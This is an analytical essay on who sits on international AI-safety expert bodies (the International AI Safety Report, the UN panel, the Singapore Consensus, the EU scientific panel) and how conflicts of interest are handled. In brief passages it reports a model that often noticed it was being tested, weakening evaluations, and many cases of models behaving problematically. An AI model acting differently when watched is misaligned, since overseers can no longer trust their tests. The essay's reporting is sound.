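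The balance is much worse among the writers. Nine of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition worked at American universities. None was listed with an employer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and only Kwan Yee Ng of Beijing-based Concordia AI was listed with a Chinese one. Four of the 24 senior advisers held posts in Brazil, Chile or China. Poorer countries are therefore best represented in the role with the least power over the text. The 2025 edition had a section on the "global AI R&D divide", the gap between countries that can develop advanced AI and those that can't. The 2026 contents list has no such section, although Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda still had nominees.

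### The missing American

The United States had a seat in both 2025 lists. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce held it in January, and Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the same department, held it in July. The US is the only one of the original 30 countries missing from the list of nominating countries in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) on Bengio's website, gives the same total of 29 nations, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU.

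Bengio confirmed the American withdrawal when the report came out, saying the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and no American official seems to have publicly given a reason.

American officials may have disliked something in the text, or the administration may have been avoiding international commitments in general. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The American speech at the UN that February fits the second explanation, because the US delegate objected to international bodies having authority over AI. But the International AI Safety Report has no authority and recommends no policies, and American officials had taken part in the first edition, so the speech is weak evidence about the separate decision on the report.

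Bengio's word "sign" implies endorsement, but formally there was nothing to sign. Nominees give technical feedback, and the report's disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. If the administration still wanted its name off the list, it must have thought that readers would take the name as endorsement, and they probably would. Other governments use the length of the list to argue that the findings are widely agreed on, as the British and Indian ministers more or less do in their forewords.

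The withdrawal supports the argument that a seat commits a government to something, since a government would have no reason to refuse an empty gesture. It also shows how little control the organisers have, because a state can see the drafts, comment on them and leave before publication. The withdrawal had little practical effect, since the writers lost one source of comments but kept their American colleagues. It matters more politically, because most of the frontier companies are American and their own government is best able to act on the report.

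### The British secretariat

The UK government is much more involved in the International AI Safety Report than any other government. It commissioned the report, chose the chair and owns the copyright, and the secretariat's contact address is at its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Johnson, the British nominee, is that department's chief scientific adviser.

The UK's AI Security Institute also supplies most of the secretariat. In January 2025 eight of the ten staff came from the institute and two from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. By 2026 the secretariat had grown to 14, nine from the British institute and five from Mila. Secretariats handle invitations, deadlines and comments, and this one also advises the chair on recruitment. The British institute also has an interest in the subject, because it tests models and the report assesses how well such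 tests work.

In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio thanked the British government for agreeing to give the scientists complete independence. No contributor appears to have complained of British interference, and a project on this scale needs an institution to run it. The arrangement is still lopsided, since many Western readers would have asked harder questions if a secretariat from another government, such as China's science ministry, had organised the same report under the same guarantees.

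### How the UN chose its 40

The UN has involved governments less. Three UN bodies reviewed applications, according to the news agency AP (2026): the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for communications technology), the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. No more than two members may share a nationality, and the panel has 19 women and 21 men, according to the United Nations FAQ.

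The FAQ lists the selection criteria but not how much weight each one carried, and it does not identify the candidates whom states nominated, so outsiders can't tell how much "due consideration" a nomination earned. The reviewers still have a role, because the digital office coordinates the panel's secretariat with staff from the other two agencies. Oweke writes that member states had wanted to limit the UN to administrative and logistical support, partly because its agencies compete for mandates and money. According to the FAQ, the secretariat may also give "substantive support" when the panel asks for it, but it does not direct the scientific work.

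Amandeep Gill, who heads the UN's digital office, was the UN's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel in 2025. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras was India's nominee and now sits on the UN panel. Besides Ravindran and Bengio, three of the UN panel's 40 members have worked on the International AI Safety Report: Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers, and Hoda Heidari as a writer in 2025.

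### The vote in the General Assembly

The Assembly would normally have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the members voted 117 to 2 in favour. The US and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China.

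The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the panel went far beyond the UN's proper role, AP reported. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she complained about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The complaint about authority is hard to reconcile with the panel's powers, since it can't set rules or prescribe policy. The complaint about transparency has more substance, for the reasons above. Delegates who supported the panel had related concerns. Britain's representative asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The resolution that created the panel had left those procedures open because, Oweke explains, governments could not agree on them.

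Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov. The Ukrainian delegate described him as Russia's nominee and said he had close links with Russian institutions, including a management post at a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Delegates had to vote on the list as a whole, which Mexico's representative said he regretted. Ukraine could therefore only accept all 40 people, reject them all or abstain.

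This case is a fair example of the objection to state nominees, and the personal-capacity rule does not fully answer it. The rule worked well for Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado professor, who took their seats even though the American government had voted against the panel. On the Expert Advisory Panel, the American seat belonged to the government and disappeared when the government lost interest.

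States were again divided in late November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum where the panel presents its reports. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian news site 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. It lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and Brazil, India and China among the supporters.

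Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, had mainly procedural objections. Cuba's delegate wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role in setting the rules for AI. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next dialogue. The full Assembly was due to vote in December. Neither news account mentions any change to the panel's membership, but most of the governments that accepted its 40 members in February could no longer agree on a text about supporting them.

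### Where the UN's members come from, and where they work

The 40 members have 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Fifteen members come from the UN's Western European and Others regional group, which includes Canada, the US, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. Ten come from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The Western group has about 15% of the UN's member states and 38% of the seats, while Africa has 28% of the states and 20% of the seats. No member is a national of Indonesia or Bangladesh, which together have more than 450 million people, or of any Central Asian country.

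That is still a much wider spread than on the Expert Advisory Panel. When the Assembly appointed the 40 members, 17 were nationals of countries that the World Bank did not class as high-income. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists most members' posts as well as their nationality, and counting those 17 by where they work gives a different result.

Five of them have their main post at a university in a richer country:

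| Member | Nationality | University |
|---|---|---|
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | Luxembourg |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton, US |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | ETH Zürich, Switzerland |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon, US |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Dalhousie, Canada |

Counting Maria Ressa, the co-chair, would bring the total to six, because she is a professor at Columbia University in New York and also runs the news site Rappler in the Philippines. Counting Alvitta Ottley, of Washington University in St. Louis, would bring it to seven. The World Bank classes her country, Saint Kitts and Nevis, as high-income, but it belongs to the bloc of developing countries at the UN.

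African members are the most likely to work abroad, and four of the eight are in the table. Only Vukosi Marivate, at the University of Pretoria, and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, at Makerere University in Uganda, have their main posts at African universities. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde runs her own company, CoastGIS.

Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, and Orji is a fellow of the African Academy of Sciences, so these members haven't necessarily lost touch with home. People who have worked on more than one continent may see things that colleagues who stayed in one place miss. But these members' salaries, laboratories and students come from American, Canadian or European universities, which probably also shape much of their sense of which questions matter. The government of Senegal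 or Nigeria may be only partly satisfied if it wanted someone familiar with its ministries and budgets.

The nationality cap works similarly for the United States. Two members are American, but seven work at American institutions or, in Palmer's case, retired from one. Princeton has two, Dieng and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia. If the UN had capped members by country of work, at least five of the seven could not have served. That would also have put scientists from poorer countries at a disadvantage for moving to where the research money is.

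### What the 40 do

Of the 40, 28 work mainly at universities, three at public research organisations and seven at companies, including four at American technology firms. A later section covers those four's possible conflicts of interest. The other two are Ressa and Bilal Mateen, the chief AI officer at the health nonprofit PATH. None of the 40 works mainly for a government ministry, whereas the Expert Advisory Panel has 15 officials and government advisers. Several of the 40 do advise their governments, including Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the Japanese cabinet office's expert committee on AI strategy.

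The disciplines are a surprise. Given the UN panel's broad remit, one would expect its members to come from many fields.

| Main field | Members |
|---|---|
| Computer science and AI | 31 |
| Physics | 2 (Melahat Bilge Demirköz, Román Orús) |
| Medicine | 1 (Mateen) |
| Geography | 1 (Dramé) |
| Philosophy | 1 (Mark Coeckelbergh) |
| Social science | 1 (Sonia Livingstone) |
| Law and governance | 1 (Neznamov) |
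| Economics | 1 (Teo) |
| Journalism | 1 (Ressa) |

More than three-quarters of those selected are computer scientists. The 2026 International AI Safety Report drew fewer than a third of its writers from that field. Dramé and Teo both now work on AI systems, so they could also go in the first row. The selectors put outstanding expertise in AI and related fields first, and they achieved variety in nationality and gender but not in academic training.

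The first row does contain a lot of variety. El-Assady, Orji, Ottley and Juho Kim of South Korea study how people interact with computers. Korolova works on the effects of algorithms on society, and Heidari on fairness. They are the kind of people Lazar and Nelson wanted on such panels, whatever their degrees. Specialists in the severe risks of frontier models are scarcer. Bengio is one, Maximilian Nickel of Meta works on alignment, and Qinghua Lu of CSIRO has contributed to national and international safety work. No member's entry mentions biological weapons or the labour market, although both are standard topics in reports on AI risk. The panel can draw on outside knowledge by setting up working groups and consulting experts informally, but its members would then depend on people who were not selected through an open call.

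## The case for including staff of frontier companies

Seven of the UN panel's 40 members work for companies, but according to the published lists no writer of the International AI Safety Report worked for a frontier company while on the team. The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, invited staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to the same meetings as professors and officials, and in 2026 it gave the companies' industry body a seat on its steering committee. One reason to include company staff is that they see models and incidents that nobody else sees. Another is that companies may be more willing to fund and use a research agenda that their own people helped to write.

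### What outsiders can't see

Frontier companies use new models internally before releasing them, increasingly to build the next models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI systems took over most AI research. They define an intelligence explosion as a speed-up that fits years of progress into months or less, and write that much of the data needed to judge whether one is likely exists only inside the companies.

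Their central calculation depends heavily on that data. It uses *r*, the returns to research effort, which weighs the growth in research labour that better AI brings against the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Estimates from historical data put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If it stayed there after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

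That is a very large claim to base on limited historical data. To estimate *r* better, researchers would need to know how companies divide their spending between human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. They would also need to know whether experiments must get bigger as models do. If so, the available data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. People who run such experiments at a frontier company probably have a much better idea of the answer than anyone else.

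Companies also know about incidents that outsiders have never heard of. Olson (2026) writes in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that Axios had revealed OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did things outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have caused real harm. Still, a panel drawn entirely from universities would not have known the number, and might have treated the few published cases as rare accidents.

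Governments have the same problem. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, warned when she opened the 2026 meeting that countries may come to rely on systems they can't fully inspect, and that policymakers may have little idea how those systems work when something goes wrong (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

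Confidentiality agreements weaken this argument because they still apply to employees who join a panel. For example, an OpenAI employee can't share unpublished test results with a committee in Singapore. Employees can tell the other panelists that a published estimate looks wrong or that a proposed experiment wouldn't work on a large model. These comments are useful, but the other panelists often can't check them.

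Outsiders can also get access to companies' models and data without giving companies a seat on the panel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its tests couldn't give reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Apollo could find this out because Anthropic let it test the model. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider making companies report key figures to the government and to independent auditors. Panels would then have less need of company staff as informants, but for now the staff are one of the few sources available.

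### Whether companies will use the agenda

Much safety research is hard to do without a frontier model and a lot of computing power, and companies have both. A university panel can recommend new ways to monitor AI agents, but only developers can build these methods into the products most people use. Including developers' staff on a panel also helps it learn before publication if they think an idea is impractical.

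Both editions of the Singapore document identify "areas of mutual interest", where rival companies could cooperate on safety without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share safety information. This claim depends on what companies would be willing to share, which professors aren't well placed to judge. Someone who works at Anthropic or Alibaba can at least say whether their managers would ever agree.

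There is little evidence that participation leads to funding. At the 2026 meeting, Teo said she was encouraged by offers of money for the research projects prioritised in the Singapore Consensus, but she named no donors or amounts. *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore government agency that ran the meeting, still described a need to speed up investment in safety research so that it could keep pace with commercial development. The same complaint had been made in 2025.

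The argument about use has a bigger problem. In the 2026 text, Bengio and colleagues state that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them and are held to account. If that is right, a shared list of research topics doesn't address the main obstacle. A research engineer who helps improve the list usually has no power over what the company releases. Still, the passage suggests that including company staff didn't keep criticism of companies out of the text.

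### Who came to Singapore

The 2025 and 2026 documents list every contributor with an employer. The table counts each committee member, writer and other contributor once. It leaves out five people whom the 2026 edition lists only as secretariat staff. It counts anyone with two employers under the one printed first.

| Listed employer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI | 9 | 5 |
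| Microsoft | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance or Huawei | 0 | 4 |
| Other company | 8 | 12 |
| Frontier Model Forum | 1 | 1 |
| University | 32 | 24 |
| Research institute | 15 | 11 |
| Nonprofit, think tank or similar | 25 | 40 |
| Government or international organisation | 21 | 17 |
| Total | 113 | 115 |

The classification of some small organisations is uncertain. The AI Verify Foundation, for example, counts as a nonprofit, although IMDA set it up. The 2025 list may also be slightly incomplete, because *Participants of SCAI 2025* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025), on the host's website, includes Joey Zhou of the Singapore research agency A\*STAR, who isn't named in the printed document.

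Google DeepMind accounts for most of the fall in the first row, going from four people in 2025 to one in 2026. OpenAI went from two to one and Anthropic from one to two, while Meta had one each time. The xAI entry was Dan Hendrycks, who only advised the company, so the number of employees fell from eight to five. Carnegie Mellon's Zico Kolter counts as an academic in 2025, but he was also on OpenAI's board.

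In the first three rows, the total for large model developers went from 11 people in 2025, all from American companies, to ten in 2026, four of them from Chinese companies. Including the Chinese companies considerably strengthens the argument about use. The 2026 text treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as a growing source of misuse, and estimates that they trail the best closed models by three to 12 months. Alibaba publishes some of the world's most widely used open-weight models. It and other developers of such models would have to test them for misuse before release, since no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by contrast, had no Chinese developer even among its reviewers.

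However, the company staff didn't return in 2026. About a third of the people on that year's list had also taken part in 2025, including all eight members of the first planning committee. Of the nine people in the first row, only Hendrycks returned, and by then his listed employer was the Center for AI Safety. The companies may have picked whoever was available, or the organisers may have wanted new people. Either way, the company staff came only once, while the academics had a year's head start.

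The growth came mainly from nonprofits, which went from 25 people to 40. The Future of Life Institute had six people in 2026, one more than OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta combined. The headcount gives little support to the concern that companies dominate the Singapore Consensus.

The next table groups the same people by the home country of their listed organisation. Google DeepMind counts as American because Google owns it.

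| Home country of listed employer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 33 |
| Singapore | 21 | 29 |
| China | 15 | 21 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 6 |
| Canada | 8 | 5 |
| France | 4 | 3 |
| Other countries | 6 | 9 |
| International body | 2 | 3 |
| Unclear | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 113 | 115 |

The "other" countries in 2025 were Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. In 2026 they were Switzerland, India, South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. This count is reasonably close to the organisers' figures of 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026.

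American organisations fell from nearly two-fifths of the list to under a third, while Singapore and China together rose from 36 people to 50. Timing probably explains part of this. Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, noted that the 2025 meeting took place while Singapore was hosting ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which had drawn some 8,500 people. American researchers and engineers were already in town. In 2026 ICLR met in Brazil, so a company had to decide that the Singapore meeting alone was worth the trip.

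This may also explain who the company participants were. According to the job titles on the host's website, two of Google DeepMind's four participants in 2025 were a research engineer and a software engineer. Engineers know more about how models behave than about company strategy, so their inclusion fits the argument about knowledge better than the argument about use.

### Who wrote the text and who steered it

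For the 2025 edition, the planning committee prepared a consultation draft from existing research agendas. Song and colleagues list the sources as the International AI Safety Report and 13 other frameworks. Three of the 13 are from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A fourth is named after Laura Weidinger, a Google DeepMind researcher. Others came from the UK's AI safety institute, the American standards agency NIST and various academics.

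The companies therefore influenced the draft before any of their staff had commented on it. This was reasonable, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish some of the most detailed safety agendas, and a synthesis that left them out would have been odd. But it makes the companies' agreement less impressive, because a company gives up very little when its staff endorse topics it has already said it plans to study.

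In 2026 the organisers again started from the International AI Safety Report and recent research agendas, but this time they did not name the agendas. They sent the draft to both the steering committee and the participants, which suggests the writers had prepared it. The three lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, the Beijing nonprofit. The other four writers came from IMDA, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. No employee of a frontier company was on the writing team in either year.

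Developers had a more direct part in the 2026 companion report on agents. It sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving each one only the permissions it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. For each principle, it describes technical practices drawn from industry, using input from leading developers. This is the best example in either edition of what companies can offer, because engineers often work out good practice on the job long before anyone publishes it. However, a report based on what companies already do may include practices that aren't good enough.

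Between the two meetings, Concordia AI, the Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, all nonprofits, held a preparatory workshop with IMDA's support. In its invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, Concordia AI asked people to discuss what was working in the 2025 priorities and what was missing. Staff of all three organisations then took part in the 2026 meeting.

The committees had most of the power over the agenda. The table lists all 14 members from 2026 and whether each also served in 2025.

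| Member | Employer in the 2026 list | On the 2025 committee |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila | Yes |
| Tegan Maharaj | Mila | Yes |
| Luke Ong | Nanyang Technological University | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Yes |
| Dawn Song | University of California, Berkeley | Yes |
| Max Tegmark | Future of Life Institute | Yes |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | Yes |
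| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua University | Yes |
| Mohan Kankanhalli | National University of Singapore | No |
| Lee Wan Sie | IMDA | No |
| Chris Meserole | Frontier Model Forum | No |
| Brian Tse | Concordia AI | No |
| Andrew Yao | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | No |
| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Lab | No |

Four of the six newcomers, all but Yao and Zhou, had attended the 2025 meeting. People at Chinese organisations held five of the 14 seats, up from two of eight. Zhou's employer, Shanghai AI Lab, is a state-backed institute that trains its own general-purpose models, so he too can speak as a developer. Four of his colleagues were also on the 2026 list.

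Meserole's arrival is the clearest change for the companies. As head of the Frontier Model Forum, he can tell the committee what several companies would accept and take its ideas back to them, which supports the argument about use. He does much less for the argument about knowledge, because he doesn't train models and his organisation sees only what its members choose to share. The organisers gave the companies' representative a seat on the committee but kept the people who work on the models among the commenters.

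One member out of 14 can't outvote the others, but he can object to a topic before the other participants know anyone proposed it.

### The host's part

Singapore's government organised both meetings. In 2025 IMDA ran the event with support from Teo's ministry, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. Each year the list included eight staff of Singapore government bodies, and two IMDA officials helped to coordinate the writing. In 2026 IMDA also joined the steering committee and supplied four of the seven secretariat staff.

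The 2025 meeting came at a good time for Singapore, a small, neutral host. At the Paris AI summit that February, the US and the UK had refused to sign the joint declaration. Euronews (2025) quoted Tegmark as saying that Paris had left people with the mistaken impression that there was no agreement. Singapore's government chose not to wait for the next summit, which was a year away in India. It had good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and could invite American and Chinese researchers without either side seeming to be in charge.

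In 2025, Teo told participants that they would "co-create a roadmap" for safety research and that their work would feed into a meeting of digital ministers a month later. GovInsider's *Singapore launches upgraded version of Southeast Asia's LLM MERaLiON* (2025) reports that ministers from 18 countries then based a closed-door discussion on the resulting document. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials recommended it to governments and developers as a research roadmap. The host's officials therefore helped to write a scientific text that their minister would present to other governments.

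Singapore also has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies. In her 2026 speech, Teo said that she wanted the country to become a leading AI hub, and that trust was part of what it could offer to companies deciding where to put research centres. As a host hoping for that investment, Singapore has a reason to avoid a text that would embarrass the companies. Yet in the same speech she told those building the most powerful systems that they were no longer making ordinary consumer products, and asked them to be more open about what their systems can do. As a small country that buys AI from abroad, Singapore also has good reasons to want safe products.

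The host may have influenced the choice of topics too. Before the 2026 meeting, Teo agreed in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that systems of many AI agents would come up there, and one of the companion report's ten principles deals with them. But anyone following the field in early 2026 could have predicted that topic.

### Company and university scientists as co-authors

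People listed as contributors to the Singapore Consensus can say that they only commented on it. The 22 people who wrote the paper on an intelligence explosion have less room to do so, because they put their names to a specific argument. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Bengio, Song and Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who left Google and has since warned about AI's dangers, are also authors. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the research summary by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the paper's publication date as 28 September 2026.

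Only Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz are listed solely under a company. The economist Anton Korinek is listed under both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Thirteen authors, including Korinek, have a university post, and the remaining six work for nonprofits and similar groups. Company authors are far more senior in this paper than in the Singapore lists, but none is listed under Google DeepMind, xAI or a Chinese company.

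Staff of frontier companies signed proposals that would bind their own employers. With their co-authors, they ask governments to consider placing auditors inside frontier companies, and propose a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities and the option to shut down risky experiments. They also write that losing control of highly capable systems could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. OpenAI's chief scientist has more to lose from such rules than a professor does, so his support is stronger evidence that the proposals are workable.

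The signatures of company staff can also be read as self-interested, because leading companies may cope with strict rules more easily than smaller rivals, and a warning that AI will soon improve itself promotes their products. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) reports that the company authors signed in a personal capacity, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft haven't promised anything.

The company authors don't seem to have contributed much private data. The paper's best-known figures are Anthropic's estimate that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, and its report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May. Both come from cited documents that any academic could have quoted. Pachocki and Clark may have improved the argument by pointing out mistakes, but readers can't tell whether they did.

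Their names probably did more for the paper's reception. Olson mentions OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in the first sentence of the Axios article. Politicians who discount warnings from academics may listen when the same warning comes from people who build the systems.

The academics on the paper were already involved in other expert work on AI safety. Bengio, Mindermann, Tom Davidson, Sam Manning and Girish Sastry have worked on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Song, Mindermann, Alan Chan and Jeff Clune have taken part in the Singapore meetings. The paper shows that three prominent company scientists agree with this group, but it doesn't show that the wider field does.

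Song's affiliation may also be out of date. The paper lists her only under Berkeley, as both Singapore documents do, but Jeong (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24, calls her Meta's vice-president for AI research. Jeong doesn't say when Song took the job. If she already had it when the 2026 steering committee met, the committee had a member from a frontier company as well as one from the companies' industry body.

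## Keeping companies and their funders out

Singapore's organisers invited company staff partly for their knowledge, while the European Commission barred anyone who works for an AI company from the EU panel. Much of the difference comes from what the EU panel does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it can warn the Commission that a model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can then demand documents, test the model and place extra duties on its developer. A Google employee on that panel would be voting on whether Google or one of its rivals should face those duties.

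### Salaries and grants

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, urged the Commission to adopt strict exclusion before the rules existed. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), it argued, among other things, that AI companies would challenge the panel's decisions in court and would win if the panel wasn't impartial. A drug company had won such a case against the Commission and the EU's medicines agency in March 2024. By this argument, even an honest company employee on the panel would be a legal risk, because a rival could use that person's presence to overturn a sound decision.

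Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan, who signed the letter, were just as worried about funding other than salaries. They wrote that AI companies had spent years building up think tanks and capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly. A professor whose laboratory runs on a company's grants may hesitate to criticise the company, even if it has never employed them. Without being asked for anything, researchers can work out which findings might lose them next year's money. Those who already agree with the company probably also find it easier to get its grants.

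The AI Act requires the Commission to "actively manage" conflicts of interest among the experts. Shrishak and Ryan thought this impossible, quoting David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who argued that conflicts have to be eliminated because nobody can manage them. Michaels was writing about other industries. A later section covers studies of medical panels.

They also expected exclusion to do little harm, since the Commission and the member states already fund many of the best academics. They suggested that if there were too few independent experts, the Commission could put experts who were not independent on the Advisory Forum, a separate body under the AI Act.

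### What the EU's rules require

The Commission accepted most of the argument about salaries but less of the argument about grants. According to the legal news service LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the Commission's first draft required members to have no conflict of interest at all. The final regulation narrowed this to independence from AI providers. During their two-year term, members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

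The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) words the ban slightly more strictly, extending it to the time of application and to any contract with a provider, whether or not the contract could affect the applicant's judgement. This could matter for outside testers, who often must sign an agreement with a company before examining an unreleased model. Read literally, the call would rule them out, while the regulation leaves the Commission room to decide that a confidentiality agreement would not affect a tester's judgement.

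Applicants had to list their other interests on a declaration form, including ties to any business or nonprofit with an interest in the panel's field.

| Interest to declare | Period |
|---|---|
| Jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal work | Past five years |
| Part in an organisation's decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory body | Past five years |
| Research support for the applicant or the applicant's institution | Past five years |
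| Shares worth over €10,000, or 5% of the votes, in one company | Current |
| Patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect | Current |
| Expert testimony, and posts in which the applicant represented interests or defended an opinion | Past five years |
| Relevant interests of a spouse, child or parent | Not specified |

A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. Commission staff decide whether it amounts to a conflict, and if it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as keeping them out of certain meetings or votes. The EU therefore excludes people for employment and manages nearly all other interests, though ICCL said such interests couldn't be managed.

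Grants are treated more leniently. A company usually signs a research grant with a university, so the professor who spends the money may have no contract with the company. The professor still has to declare the grant, but so does any colleague whose institution received company money, and most large universities have some. A yes on this question therefore means almost nothing without the details. The form has columns for the activity, dates, organisation and description, but not for the amount.

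The question about defending an opinion is more unusual. Someone from a nonprofit who has held a post arguing for strict AI laws must declare it, as a company lobbyist must. The EU therefore collects some information about members' prior views, but only if they held a position that involved defending those views.

The Commission must publish all the declarations, and it does so on its page about the panel, in a single file with the members' biographies. It can dismiss members who break the rules and replace them from a reserve list of qualified applicants.

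These rules do much less to protect the panel from the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat, and members can adopt rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. Members get paid for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for an alert they prepare on their own initiative, even one that shows the Commission missed something.

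### Who got the seats

The European Commission appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes them as independent experts with experience in frontier AI, engineering, auditing, industry and societal impact.

Of the panel's members, 49 are nationals of EU countries, Norway or Iceland, one more than the minimum of 48. Every EU member state has at least one national on the panel. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three, and Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 seats the quota left open to other nationals, so the quota may have excluded some expertise, in addition to any excluded by the ban on company staff. Most of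 the frontier companies, and many of the people who study their models, are in the United States.

Most members work at universities, and the rest work for public bodies, independent research groups or civil society. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, according to the network itself (ELLIS, 2026). Five, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. The Commission's rules keep members independent of companies but do not prevent ties among members.

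Safety nonprofits also supplied several panelists. Mantas Mazeika works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026). Markus Anderljung comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Adam Gleave from the research group FAR.AI, and Marius Hobbhahn from Apollo Research, which tests frontier models.

Former employees of AI companies can join, and at least two did. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024, and Jacob Hilton was a researcher there before him. Both would have had to declare this under the five-year rule. Former employees know how a company works and no longer depend on it for a salary, although they may still own its shares or have fallen out with it.

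Companies instead got seats on the Advisory Forum, alongside academics and civil society groups, The Brussels Times reported. The forum has 174 members, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). It advises on standards and on problems in applying the law, but it cannot issue alerts about particular models. This is close to what ICCL had proposed for experts with conflicts of interest.

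Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was less strict in choosing her own advisers. Within a week, Haeck (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* that she had chosen Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, to advise on industrial uses of AI. Siemens sells AI systems to factories, so the panel's rules would probably have excluded him.

### Disclosure at the UN

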